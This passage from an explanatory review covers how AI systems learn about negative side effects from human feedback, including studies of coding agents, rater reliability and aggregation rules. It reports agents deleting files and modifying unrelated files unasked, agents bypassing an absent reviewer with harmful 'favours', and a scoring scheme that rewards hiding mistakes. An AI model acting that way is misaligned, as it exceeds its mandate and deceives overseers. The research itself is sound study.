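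The pushback label's breadth is a bigger problem for learning about side effects than its accuracy. The label covers complaints about plain task failure, such as "This still doesn't work," as well as complaints about side effects. The "correction" category even includes users who change their minds, such as someone who decides to skip the tests after all. In one session, a user asked for an update to a project's introductory document and interrupted when the agent started running installation commands instead. This was a task failure and possibly also a side effect, since the user hadn't asked the agent to install anything.

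Nobody knows what share of the 45.7% concerns side effects. An agent that treated all of these complaints as evidence of side effects would learn to penalise unfinished work, and would no longer keep the task reward separate from the penalty function. To avoid this, it would first have to sort the complaints. The labelling model's 67% accuracy on four fairly broad categories suggests that sorting them is not easy.

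The timing of interruptions is informative about $v$. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last step was to move from planning to carrying out the plan, a step that makes up only 0.1% of all the agents' actions. A short written plan is much easier to check than a long series of edits, and the user can object before the agent changes any code. An agent that shows users what it is about to do can therefore collect some reports without causing the damage first.

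### Who is missing from the record

SWE-chat covers only 589 developers, all of whom had installed Entire.io, a tool that logs coding sessions, and had chosen to publish their logs. About 16% of the sessions came from the project that makes the tool. People who want a searchable record of their agent's work probably watch it more closely than most, so their report rate may well be higher than the average user's.

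The collection also leaves out some of the unhappiest users, because the log never reaches the public project if a developer abandons everything the agent did. Baumann and colleagues calculate how much this could affect their success ratings, which a language model assigned on a scale from 0 to 100. The average is 73.2, but it would be 58.6 if another 20% of sessions had been abandoned and scored zero.

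Users sometimes reject an agent's code without saying so. Only 59.4% of the code that the agents wrote ended up in the code that users saved to their projects, and users chose not to keep most of the rest. Deleting a line is arguably a more considered judgement than sending an irritated message, but an agent that learns only from the conversation can't learn from deletions.

### What users let through

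The same sessions contain some evidence of what users miss. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that scans code for known security weaknesses, on each project before and after every saved change. Changes introduced 0.47 weaknesses per 1,000 lines in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code, compared with 0.12 in sessions where people wrote all of it. Yet users pushed back about equally often in both kinds of session. Users had accepted all the code containing these weaknesses, so any pushback had not removed them.

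By contrast, users pushed back on 74% of messages about the visual side of their software, the joint-highest rate among the 20 topics that the researchers identified. Users can easily see a misplaced button, but they may not notice a security weakness until someone exploits it. The comparison is rough, because people also have strong tastes in visual design. A third of the weaknesses were violations of a single rule, which forbids referring to outside automation scripts by a label that can later point to different code. Some developers know about this risk and accept it, so their silence doesn't mean they failed to notice it.

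*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured unrequested changes directly, without any users. It gave coding agents narrow tasks in 115 real projects, such as completing one function, deleting one file, or running a function and reporting the result. It then examined the agents' logs and compared each project with its original state. One of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour it looked for was failing the task, but most of the others can occur even when the agent completes the task.

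The contrast is starkest for Claude Code, using the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, on tasks that involved running or testing a function:

| Outcome | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Failed the task | 0.5% |
| Left behind files that nobody requested | 79% |
| Changed the computing environment unnecessarily | 28% |
| Used excessive computing resources | 19% |
| Modified unrelated files | 8.5% |

Someone who looked only at the answer would have almost nothing to complain about. But these rates count events, like $N$ for the rug, and don't measure how much anyone would mind them. Many developers wouldn't mind a leftover test file, especially since the testing tasks allowed the agent to create a separate test setup when it needed one. They would mind deletions more. On tasks that involved deleting a file or moving a function to another file, the same agent deleted files without being asked in 12% of cases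 and failed the task in only 2%.

The failure rates are less certain than the counts of extra files. A language model judged whether each task had succeeded, and in a sample of 200 it agreed with human judges only 72% of the time. Finding extra files only requires comparing the project's files directly. The agents ran on models from 2025, so agents on newer models may behave differently.

Researchers could estimate the report rate for each kind of side effect by combining the two kinds of evidence. SWE-chat records users' reactions but has no independent list of side effects, apart from the security scan, while Do and colleagues have such a list but no users. Researchers would need to run the same file comparisons on real sessions and check which unrequested changes drew a complaint.

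### Simulating the user's reaction

A recorded session shows how a user reacted to what the agent did, but not how they would have reacted to something else. If a developer objected that an agent saved its changes too early, sending that objection to an agent that waited makes no sense. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) tries to supply the missing reactions with a simulated user.

The user simulator starts from 89 recorded sessions, some of them from SWE-chat. For each session, language models infer what the user wanted, what would have satisfied them, and what led them to raise or drop each request. A new agent then attempts the same work. After each of its turns, the simulator checks the agent's actions against the user's criteria, updates the list of open requests, and writes a reply in the user's style.

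To test the simulator, Kim and colleagues replayed each session with two versions of an agent. They instructed one to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to and the other to avoid them. If the simulated user reacts as the real one would, the second version should do better. Each version's score was the share of the user's goals that it met, multiplied by

$$\frac{n_{\text{real}} + 1}{n_{\text{sim}} + 1},$$

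where $n_{\text{real}}$ and $n_{\text{sim}}$ are the numbers of messages that the real and simulated users sent after the opening request. An agent that met 80% of the goals with three follow-up messages, where the real user had needed seven, would score $0.8 \times 8/4 = 1.6$.

The version that avoided the objectionable actions won 66.3% of the comparisons, with ties counting as half a win. With three other simulators it won between 50.6% and 55.6%, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The simulated users therefore respond to behaviour that bothered the real ones, but not very reliably. In a separate study, 16 people read simulated replies based on their own sessions and marked 49% as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them.

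The simulator's report rate is unrealistic in two ways. The simulated user reads every action the agent takes, so $v$ is close to 1, while a real person may only skim. The simulator also treats anything the real user let pass as acceptable and doesn't react to behaviour that never came up in the recording, so $q$ is 0 for an unfamiliar side effect. For example, if a developer never noticed the files an agent left behind, a simulation of that developer won't object to them.

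A simulated user like this is useful for checking whether a new agent would repeat behaviour that drew complaints before, but it can't find side effects that everyone missed. The agent's score also improves whenever it draws fewer messages, even if the reason is that it hides its mistakes.

### Harm to people nobody asks

Even a perfectly attentive user can report only what affects them or what they can see. A pedestrian splashed by an autonomous car, for example, has no way to report it. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) studied a software version of this problem, in which two coding agents help each other in ways that harm an absent team.

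The agents, Alice and Bob, work on separate tasks in a shared project. Each can edit only the files it owns. If Alice needs a change to one of Bob's files, she is supposed to ask a reviewer, who approves only changes that harm nobody else. After two practice tasks, the reviewer stops responding. Bob can still edit his own file for Alice, and the researchers call this unreviewed help a *favour*. Other teams' services depend on some of these files, but those teams have no one in the shared channel.

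In the "trap" tasks, the obvious change breaks an absent team's service, but a more careful change would satisfy Alice without breaking anything. For example, one agent needs to fetch records in larger batches. The owner of the settings file can raise the global limit from 100 to 1,000, which affects every service, or add a separate limit for that agent. The tests that the agents can run pass either way, so the agents can't detect the damage without further information. A favour counts as harmful if the absent team's own tests fail and undoing the favour makes them pass again.

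Across four models, 43.7% of the favours on trap tasks were harmful. The rate never exceeded 1.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 but reached 75.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash in one condition.

The researchers then tried different ways of telling the agents about the harm. Under the *penalty*, every agent in the channel lost 10 points for each of the absent teams' tests that failed, as much as an agent earned for passing one test of its own. The agents saw how many tests had failed but not why. Under *feedback*, they lost no points but received a report on the previous task. One version listed the error messages and the files responsible. The other also named the exact piece of code, confirmed by a check that restoring it alone made the failing test pass.

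The tests used one model, GPT-6 Luna, on 200 trap tasks per condition. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Signal to the agents | Favours | Harmful | Harmless | Requester's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 155 | 68 (43.9%) | 87 | 77.5% |
| Penalty | 141 | 34 (24.1%) | 107 | 70.5% |
| Feedback naming the files | 165 | 42 (25.5%) | 123 | 83.0% |
| Feedback naming the code | 174 | 36 (20.7%) | 138 | 83.5% |

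The penalty and the feedback that named the code each cut the number of harmful favours by about half. They differed mainly in their effect on useful help. The requester's success rate fell by 7 percentage points with the penalty and rose by 6 with the feedback.

Individual cases suggest why. In one task without the penalty, the owner made a single service keep its logs for longer, which harmed nobody. With the penalty, the owner said it had no objection to the same change but didn't make it, so the requester got nothing. An agent that knows only that its team lost 20 points can reduce the risk by helping less, but if it knows that inserting a new item at the start of a list broke someone's service, it can add the next one at the end. The penalty sometimes led agents to make careful changes rather than none.

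The difference of 5 percentage points in the harm rate between naming the files and naming the code is less convincing, because with about 170 favours in each condition it could easily be due to chance. Most of the benefit may come simply from saying which file caused the problem. Because the models differed so much without any signal, results from GPT-6 Luna may not carry over to the others.

This experiment also depends on the absent teams having written tests that detect the damage. The tests report every failure they cover, so the report rate for those failures is effectively 1 even though the people affected say nothing. Other affected non-users need something to report harm for them, such as a sensor that detects when the car splashes someone. Choudhury and colleagues' feedback would not include harms that no test or sensor covers.

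### When no single action did the damage

Feedback that identifies the cause is valuable, but users can rarely provide it. A complaint after a trip with ten pushes might be about any of 1,023 combinations, from a single push to all ten together. If the system attributes the complaint to the last push by default, it will often penalise a harmless one.

Sometimes users object to a series of actions rather than to any single one. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car whose passenger tolerates an occasional fast drive through a puddle but not frequent splashing. The penalty has to depend on the whole trip, because a separate penalty for each puddle would make the first splash as bad as the fifth.

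Srivastava and colleagues learn a *finite state controller*, a small machine with a fixed number of internal nodes that serve as its memory. They could instead add a count of splashes to the state that the car's planner uses, but each such addition multiplies the number of states and can make the original driving problem too large to solve.

After each action, a *labelling function* reduces what happened to a few facts, such as whether there was a puddle, pedestrians were nearby and the car was going fast. The controller uses these facts to move between nodes. At the end of the trip, it predicts a category of side effect, such as none, mild or severe. If the passenger objects to three or more splashes, for example, four nodes are enough to track whether there have been zero, one, two, or at least three.

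The system learns the controller from complete trips, each labelled with one category, so the user never has to say which puddle moved a trip into a worse category. The controller's nodes are hidden, so the method starts by guessing how the controller moves between them. It then estimates which node the controller was probably in at each step of each trip, adjusts the controller to fit those estimates, and repeats. This is the *expectation–maximisation* algorithm, a standard way to fit models with hidden variables.

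The planner then tracks the car's state $s$ and the controller's node $u$ together. The probability of moving to a new state $s'$ and node $u'$ after action $a$ is

$$P(u', s' \mid u, s, a) = T(s, a, s')\,\delta(u' \mid u, L(s, a, s')).$$

$T$ is the probability that the action leads to the new state, $L$ is the labelling function, and $\delta$ is the probability that the controller moves to the new node. The planner searches for the best policy that stays within the slack and keeps each category of side effect below a frequency the user will tolerate. In the puddle example, the car could drive through the first two puddles at speed and slow down for the third.

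The method still needs someone to choose the facts in advance. If the labelling function doesn't detect puddles, the controller can't count them, just as the box-pushing robot couldn't learn about rugs without a feature for the floor surface. The controller also starts over on every trip, so it can't represent a carpet that wears through across two hundred trips. Finally, "no side effect" is one of the categories it learns from. If the system puts every trip without a complaint in that category and users rarely report splashing, the controller will learn that frequent splashing is fine.

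### When several agents did it together

Harm can also come from a combination of agents. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) describes robots that push boxes across rooms with noisy floors. The loud noise occurs only when robots in adjacent rooms push boxes across those floors at the same time, so testing the robots one at a time would not reveal it.

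Penalizing each robot separately doesn't work either. Suppose the noise robots A and B make when they push together deserves a penalty of 5. Each robot is harmless alone, so A's individual penalty $x$ and B's individual penalty $y$ must both be 0, but $x + y$ must also be 5. If the system splits the penalty between them anyway, each robot learns to avoid the noisy floor even when the other is switched off.

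Choudhury and colleagues therefore assign penalties to groups of robots and add them up:

$$R_N(s, a) = \sum_{l} R_l(s_l, a_l)$$

Here $l$ is a group that can cause a side effect together, and $s_l$ and $a_l$ are the states and actions of its members. Considering each group separately also keeps the number of joint actions manageable. If four robots work in a row of rooms and each has five actions, there are $5^4 = 625$ joint actions in every situation. The three pairs of neighbours have only 25 joint actions each, or 75 in total.

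A person approves or disapproves of joint actions, and a random forest extends these judgements to new situations. Each robot learns its task separately, then coordinates with its neighbours to reduce the noise, using only actions that its slack allows. For example, one robot might wait while the other crosses.

This version relies on feedback without mistakes and on a map, provided by the designers, of which robots can interact. A person downstairs who hears the noise may not know which robots were moving, or even that there were two. The system would have to match the time of the complaint with the robots' logs, and a complaint that arrives an hour later may match several pairs of robots.

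In their 2026 experiment, Choudhury and colleagues undid a change to see whether the damage disappeared. This check can help with some joint harms but not all. Stopping either noisy robot ends the noise, so the check identifies both as part of the cause. But if two robots each drag a dirty box over the same patch of rug, removing either one's trip still leaves the rug dirty, so the check identifies neither as a cause. Testing combinations of changes would catch this, but it requires undoing events and running them again, which is usually impossible in a living room, though routine in a software project.

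## Telling reliable reports from unreliable ones

A user can identify the right push and still be wrong about its effect. Suppose the box-pushing robot works in a shared office, and three people look at the floor after the same push. Ana says the box left a mark, while Ben and Carla say it didn't. Whether it left a mark is a question about $N$, so it has one right answer and somebody is mistaken. A majority vote would dismiss Ana's complaint, so it is a poor rule if she looked closely and the other two barely glanced down.

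The robot could weigh the three reports if it knew how often each person is right, but usually nobody has checked their answers. Medical records pose the same problem, because they contain errors and the patient's true condition may be unknown. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the true answers.

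### Estimating the truth and the errors together

In the Dawid–Skene model, each push has a hidden true label, "harmful" or "harmless". Each person has an *error table*, which gives the probability of each answer for each true label. One person's table might look like this:

| True label | Says "harmful" | Says "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Harmless | 0.05 | 0.95 |

This person misses four marks in ten but rarely reports one that isn't there. Their complaint therefore multiplies the odds of harm by 12 (0.60 / 0.05), while an answer of "harmless" divides the odds by only about 2.4. If the system treats silence as "harmless", the top left entry is the report rate.

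To keep the arithmetic short, suppose Ana is right 90% of the time whatever the true label is, and Ben and Carla are each right 60% of the time. If harmful and harmless pushes are equally common, the probability that this push was harmful is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.072}{0.090} = 0.8.$$

Ana's answer outweighs the other two, and it would take six people like Ben and Carla to outweigh hers. The result also depends on the prior. If only one push in five is harmful, the same three answers give a 0.5 probability of harm.

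Dawid and Skene find the accuracies by starting with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and using it to fill in everyone's error table. They then use the tables to recalculate the probability of each true label, and repeat both steps until the probabilities and tables barely change. Srivastava and colleagues use the same algorithm, expectation–maximisation, to fit their controllers.

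Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla judge the same 100 pushes and agree exactly as often as expected from their accuracies. All three agree on 34 pushes. Ana disagrees with both of the others on 18, Ben on 24 and Carla on 24. Ana therefore matches the majority answer 82% of the time, and the other two match it 76% of the time. After five rounds, the estimated accuracies are 77% for Ana and 64% for the others, and the algorithm starts to favor Ana's answer when both of the others disagree with her. The algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", takes many more rounds to reach the correct 90%, 60% and 60%.

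Users' accuracies can be estimated from answers that nobody has checked, by comparing how often the users agree with each other. Ben and Carla agree on 52 pushes, barely more than the 50 expected if both had answered by tossing coins. Each of them agrees with Ana on 58. The simplest explanation is that Ana is usually right and that Ben and Carla are right less often.

Accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% would fit these answers equally well, with every true label reversed, so the method has to assume that people are right more often than not. It also assumes that their errors are independent and that their behaviour doesn't change over time, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) points out. If Carla repeats whatever Ben says, the two always agree, and the algorithm estimates that they are perfect and Ana is erratic. Several people also have to judge the same pushes. A private home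 may have only one witness, so the system has to treat pushes over similar rugs in different homes as the same question.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied the model to real people. In one dataset, 227 people compared pairs of chatbot answers, choosing either answer or a tie. The average estimated reliability was 0.646, compared with 0.33 for guessing. Most of the very low scores belonged to people who had judged only a few pairs, which is a good reason not to ban anyone for a low score alone.

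The researchers then trained language models on the inferred preferences, giving less weight to pairs on which reliable people disagreed. On an automated benchmark, one model's win rate rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, while another's fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%. The first model's entire gain disappeared without the reliability estimates. The method also helped on a second dataset. That dataset did not identify the annotators, so the researchers treated everyone in the same position on the list as one person. Some of the benefit may therefore come from giving less weight to close calls rather than from knowing who is reliable.

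### Trainers of an agent that acts in sequence

A robot can also estimate its trainers' reliability while it is still learning what to do. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, give each trainer $n$ a *consistency level* $C_n$, the probability that their "right" or "wrong" about an action is correct. The agent combines their feedback on action $a$ in state $s$ as

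$$\pi_F(s,a) \propto \prod_n C_n^{\Delta_n(s,a)} (1-C_n)^{\sum_{j \neq a} \Delta_n(s,j)},$$

where $\Delta_n(s,a)$ is the number of times the trainer has approved of the action minus the number of times they have disapproved. It multiplies the result by the policy that it has learned from ordinary rewards. An approval from a trainer with $C_n = 0.8$ makes an action four times as likely relative to the alternatives. At 0.5, an approval changes nothing. At 0.2, it counts against the action by the same factor of four, because this trainer is usually wrong.

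To estimate $C_n$, the agent compares each trainer's feedback with its current estimate of which action is best, which it bases on the rewards it has received and the same trainer's earlier feedback. It then averages the result over the states it visits.

Yamagata and colleagues tested the method in a small version of the game Pac-Man, with eight simulated trainers whose consistency ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. Each gave feedback about 20% of the time. The estimates of consistency converged to the true values, and the agent learned faster than one that assumed every trainer had a consistency of 0.8. In separate tests with one trainer at a time, a trainer with a consistency of 0.2 was about as useful as one with a consistency of 0.8.

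This works because the game's score independently checks the trainers. For side effects, the same check would be harmful, because the task reward leaves out the damage. Suppose the robot has learned from its task reward that the fastest route crosses the rug, and the owner keeps marking that route "wrong". The method would rate the owner as unreliable, and once the estimate of $C_n$ fell below 0.5, it would even count further complaints as evidence for crossing the rug. A system that learns about side effects has to check its users' reports against other witnesses or an inspection of the floor, not against the task reward.

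The method also gives each trainer a single average reliability, so it can't represent somebody who is careful about floors but careless about noise. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) lets reliability vary with the context and chooses both the question and the person to ask.

In a follow-up, *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) request feedback only on the actions that the agent is least sure about. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, with four simulated trainers, the agent kept a virtual adult's blood glucose in the target range for 88.6% of the training period, compared with 80.4% when it asked about random actions and 60.6% without feedback. In a simulated taxi game, selecting actions by uncertainty instead of at random made almost no difference. Erskine and colleagues leave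 collecting feedback from people to future work. People may be harder to model because, unlike the simulated trainers, they can get bored and may not err at a fixed rate.

### Why a less rational teacher can be worth asking

If the system can choose whom to ask, the obvious choice is the most reliable person. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, found that this is often wrong. They assume *Boltzmann-rational* choice, in which a teacher who compares two options makes more mistakes when the options are close in value. If option $i$ is better than option $j$ by $d$ units, the teacher picks $i$ with probability

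$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta d}},$$

where $\beta$ is the teacher's *rationality*. At $\beta = 0$ the teacher guesses, and as $\beta$ grows they almost always pick the better option.

Suppose the system is estimating how much worse it is to dirty the rug than the doormat. The table shows how often each teacher would say the rug is worse.

| Teacher's rationality | Rug worse by 1 unit | Rug worse by 3 units |
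|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 50 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The agent learns immediately from the teacher with $\beta = 50$ which outcome is worse, but that teacher will give the same answer a hundred times whether the gap is 1 or 3. Learning the order from the teacher with $\beta = 1$ takes longer, but that teacher's rate of mistakes reveals the size of the gap, which an agent needs if it weighs damage against delay.

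In simulations with 21 teachers and made-up restaurants, Barnett and colleagues chose the teacher whose answer should most improve the current estimate. This worked better than always asking the most rational teacher or picking one at random. The method first asked highly rational teachers, to learn which features were good or bad. It moved to less rational ones as the remaining uncertainty became more about how much each feature mattered.

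The result depends on how we model people's choices. If Ben clicks the wrong button 10% of the time no matter how different the options are, the agent can learn nothing about the gap from his mistakes. The same is true in the Dawid–Skene model, which assumes fixed error rates. The agent also has to know $\beta$ to infer the gap, because only the product $\beta d$ affects the answers. A teacher who picks the rug 73% of the time could have $\beta = 1$ and a gap of 1, or $\beta = 0.1$ and a gap of 10.

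*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that estimates $\beta$ from people's choices and decides both when to ask and whom. Each question reduces the agent's reward, so it asks only if the answer is likely to improve its later decisions. In a simulated recommendation task, this agent earned more reward than one that asked at random for a fixed period and then stopped. In a simulated vaccine trial, where the teachers were medical tests, a method that never used a test earned slightly more on average but never identified the best vaccine. An agent that never asks about side effects could also score well because it avoids the deductions for asking, even though it hasn't learned what the side effects are.

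Both methods assume that all teachers share the same values and differ only in how accurately they express them. If Ana cares far more than Ben about protecting the rug, the agent would treat the differences between their answers as mistakes and infer a gap that is wrong for both of them.

### Careless and hostile reports

Sometimes there are too few repeated judgements to estimate anybody's reliability, and the system needs an average that a few bad reports can't ruin. Suppose nine honest people suggest penalties of 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7 for a push over the rug, and some hostile users each enter 1,000.

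| Hostile users | Mean | Mean without the highest and lowest report | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 104.5 | 5.25 | 5 |
| 2 | 185.9 | 115.8 | 5 |
| 8 | 473.2 | 469.5 | 7 |
| 9 | 502.5 | 502.6 | 503.5 |

A single hostile user can move the mean as far as they like. A *trimmed mean*, which drops a fixed share of reports from each end, limits this influence unless the hostile reports at one end outnumber those it drops there. For example, a mean that drops 20% from each end can withstand up to 20% hostile reports. The *median*, the middle report, limits the influence of hostile users as long as fewer than half the reports are hostile. No method that treats all reports alike can do better, because once half of them are hostile, it can't tell which half is honest from the reports alone.

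Hostile users have some influence even below these limits. Eight of them raise the median from 5 to 7, the highest honest answer. Limiting answers to a scale from 0 to 10 helps all three methods, since one hostile user among ten can then move the mean by at most about one point.

Careless reports bias the mean, and collecting more reports of the same kind won't fix this. If every honest person would answer 1 on that scale but 30% of people click at random, the random clicks average 5 and raise the mean to about 2.2, while the median stays at or near 1.

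These limits apply to the share of reports, not the share of users, and the two differ greatly when honest users rarely report. Suppose a side effect happens to all 990 honest users of a product, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. They send about ten reports. If ten hostile users always complain, they send ten more, so 1% of the users supply about half the reports. One person with ten accounts could do the same. Asking a random sample of users would restore the honest majority, provided most of them answer.

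Taking the median can hide real harm even when no user is hostile. If a side effect deserves a penalty of 0 for six users and 10 for the other four, the median is 0, just as it would be if the four 10s came from vandals.

### When the unusual answer is right

Suppose the office also has a cleaning robot that sprays disinfectant, which triggers Dana's asthma. Dana calls the spray harmful every time, and her nine colleagues call it harmless. Dana agrees with them on everything else, such as scratched floors. If spraying makes up a fifth of the events they judge, she agrees with the majority 80% of the time.

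If Dana's accuracy is 0.8 and each colleague's is only 0.7, an even prior gives a probability of about 0.2% that the spray is harmful. A full error table makes matters worse, because it counts all her complaints about the spray as false alarms and so gives less weight to her complaints about scratched floors. The mistake is assuming that "harmful" has one true label for all ten people. Dana's reports and the arithmetic are both correct.

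That assumption is safe for questions about $N$, such as whether the robot sprayed the air, but not for questions about tolerance. Huang and colleagues say that their hidden true preference is "not intended to force a single objectively correct answer". But their formulas still score people by how well they match this preference, so someone with stable but unusual tastes gets a low score.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) discusses whether companies that train language models on human ratings should remove raters who give too many unexpected answers. This can be reasonable for questions about $N$, but for questions about tolerance it removes exactly the people whose answers the designers could not have guessed.

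### Asking the same people again

Unreliable people and unusual people both differ from the group, so a single round of answers can't separate them, but asking the same question again can. Suppose four people in the office each suggest a penalty for the spray on a scale from 0 to 10, then answer again a month later without seeing their first answers.

| Person | First answer | Second answer | Average |
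|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Ben | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Dana | 9 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Eli | 0 | 8 | 4 |

Dana's answers barely changed, while Eli's changed almost as much as possible. But a method that rewards agreement and looks only at averages would rate Eli as more reliable, because Eli's average is much closer to Ana's and Ben's than Dana's is.

The standard way to express this is to write person $i$'s answer on occasion $k$ as

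$$y_{ik} = \mu + b_i + e_{ik}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over everyone, $b_i$ is person $i$'s stable difference from that average, and $e_{ik}$ is whatever changes from one occasion to the next. The variance of $e_{ik}$ is $\sigma^2$, which measures within-person noise, and the variance of $b_i$ is $\tau^2$, which measures between-person disagreement.

Each person gave two answers, and half the squared difference between them estimates that person's noise variance. This is 0.5 for Ana, Ben and Dana and 32 for Eli, so the average is $\sigma^2 \approx 8.4$. The variance of the four personal averages is about 14.2. Subtracting $\sigma^2/2$, the noise that remains after averaging two answers, leaves $\tau^2 \approx 10$. Four people are far too few for a dependable estimate. Without Eli, $\sigma^2$ would be 0.5, which is why the system should also look at each person separately.

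The split determines whether more questions will help. If $n$ people each answer $m$ times, the variance of the group's average is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{nm}.$$

Asking the same people more often shrinks only the second term. It makes each person's penalty more precise, but it will never remove the difference between Dana's and Ben's. Combining their answers requires an aggregation rule rather than a better estimate of reliability.

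In Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's survey, the answers about the household robot had a standard deviation of about 1.35, so $\sigma^2 + \tau^2$ is about 1.8. Nobody answered twice, so we don't know how much of that is $\sigma^2$ and how much is $\tau^2$. Research that relies on human judgements often has this gap. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research reported asking the same people again.

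The studies that did ask again reached quite different results:

- In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people compared pairs of language-model responses on a five-point scale. When they saw the same pair later in reverse order, their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average.
- In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six people judged some images twice. The correlation between their own answers was 0.788, compared with about 0.67 between different people, so much of the apparent disagreement was noise.
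- In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people who rated a set of texts again agreed with each other more closely (a correlation of 0.678) than with their own first ratings. Most of their initial disagreement was therefore unstable.

Nobody should assume a typical ratio of $\sigma^2$ to $\tau^2$, then. A system has to measure it for each kind of side effect.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version. A complaint form may likewise get different answers if it asks about "damage" rather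 than "marks".

Discarding inconsistent raters changes the results. The more consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. The consistent raters may have thought harder about harm, but consistency doesn't prove good judgement, because a person who gives almost everything a score near 100 will also look consistent.

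Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that repeated questions can't detect people who interpret the question differently. If Ben thinks "harmful" means "dangerous" and Carla thinks it means "annoying", each can answer consistently. Their difference will show up in $\tau^2$, although a clearer question might remove it. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that repeating questions takes time and money and can make people careless. People who remember their first answer can also look steadier than they are. A sensible compromise is to repeat a few questions after a delay, starting with the people whose reports the system is about to discount.

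A hostile user can pass this test by entering 10 every time, which looks exactly like Dana's stable sensitivity. Telling the two apart requires evidence from outside the ratings, such as whether the user was in the room when the robot sprayed, or whether one person controls several accounts. It is harder to trace a harmful user from the training log after the agent has learned from their feedback.

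## Combining the judgements of people who disagree about harm

Even after a system has dealt with careless and hostile reports, honest people may disagree about how bad a side effect is, so somebody has to choose a rule for combining their judgements.

Suppose five people share a house with a cleaning robot. If the robot cleans the hall at night, it makes noise, and if it cleans in the evening, it has to move the shoes and bags people have left there. Each resident assigns a penalty to each side effect. Four sleep soundly and rate the noise 0, while the fifth, Vera, rates it 10. All five rate moved belongings 3.

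| Rule | Night noise | Moved belongings | Robot's choice | Choice if Vera rates noise 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 4 votes | 1 vote | Noise | Noise |
| Median | 0 | 3 | Noise | Noise |
| Mean | 2 | 3 | Noise | Moved belongings |
| Worst-off | 10 | 3 | Moved belongings | Moved belongings |

With majority rule, each resident votes for the side effect they mind less, and the robot needs no other information about them. Four people who would rather not look for their shoes outvote Vera, however badly she sleeps. The median is also the same whether Vera reports 10 or 10,000, and this insensitivity to extreme reports is what limits the influence of hostile users.

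The mean lets one large loss outweigh several small ones. The ratings for moved belongings add up to 15, so the robot changes its choice once Vera's rating for the noise exceeds 15. To use the mean, the robot has to know how much each person minds, as well as which option they prefer.

The worst-off rule picks the option whose highest rating is lowest. It protects Vera, but it doesn't account for how many people this harms. The robot would still move the belongings if the house had 400 sound sleepers who each rated moving them 9.

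### Comparing one person's 10 with another's

Averaging gives ten points from Vera the same weight as ten points from anyone else. Suppose she doubles both her ratings, to 20 for the noise and 6 for moved belongings. The means become 4 and 3.6, and the robot switches to the evening. Her new ratings would be the same whether she suffers twice as much as her first ratings suggested or just likes big numbers.

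The worst-off rule is sensitive to a different habit, adding the same amount to every rating. Suppose one of the sound sleepers adds 8 to both of his ratings, making them 8 and 11. The highest rating for moved belongings is now 11, so the robot cleans at night and wakes Vera. Choosing by the mean would give the same result as before, because the extra 8 raises the totals for both options equally.

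Rescaling everyone's ratings so that each person's highest is 10 does not solve the problem, because it makes moved shoes a 10 for the four sound sleepers, as bad as the noise is for Vera. The mean ratings are then 2 for the noise and 8.6 for moved belongings, and no rating Vera could give the noise would change the robot's choice. Stating penalties in a shared unit, such as minutes of waiting, would help somewhat, though a minute also matters more to some people than to others. In *Be Considerate*, a study of agents that take other people's welfare into account, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) call this a classic philosophical problem. They suggest giving people different weights to compensate, but concede that suitable weights may be hard to find.

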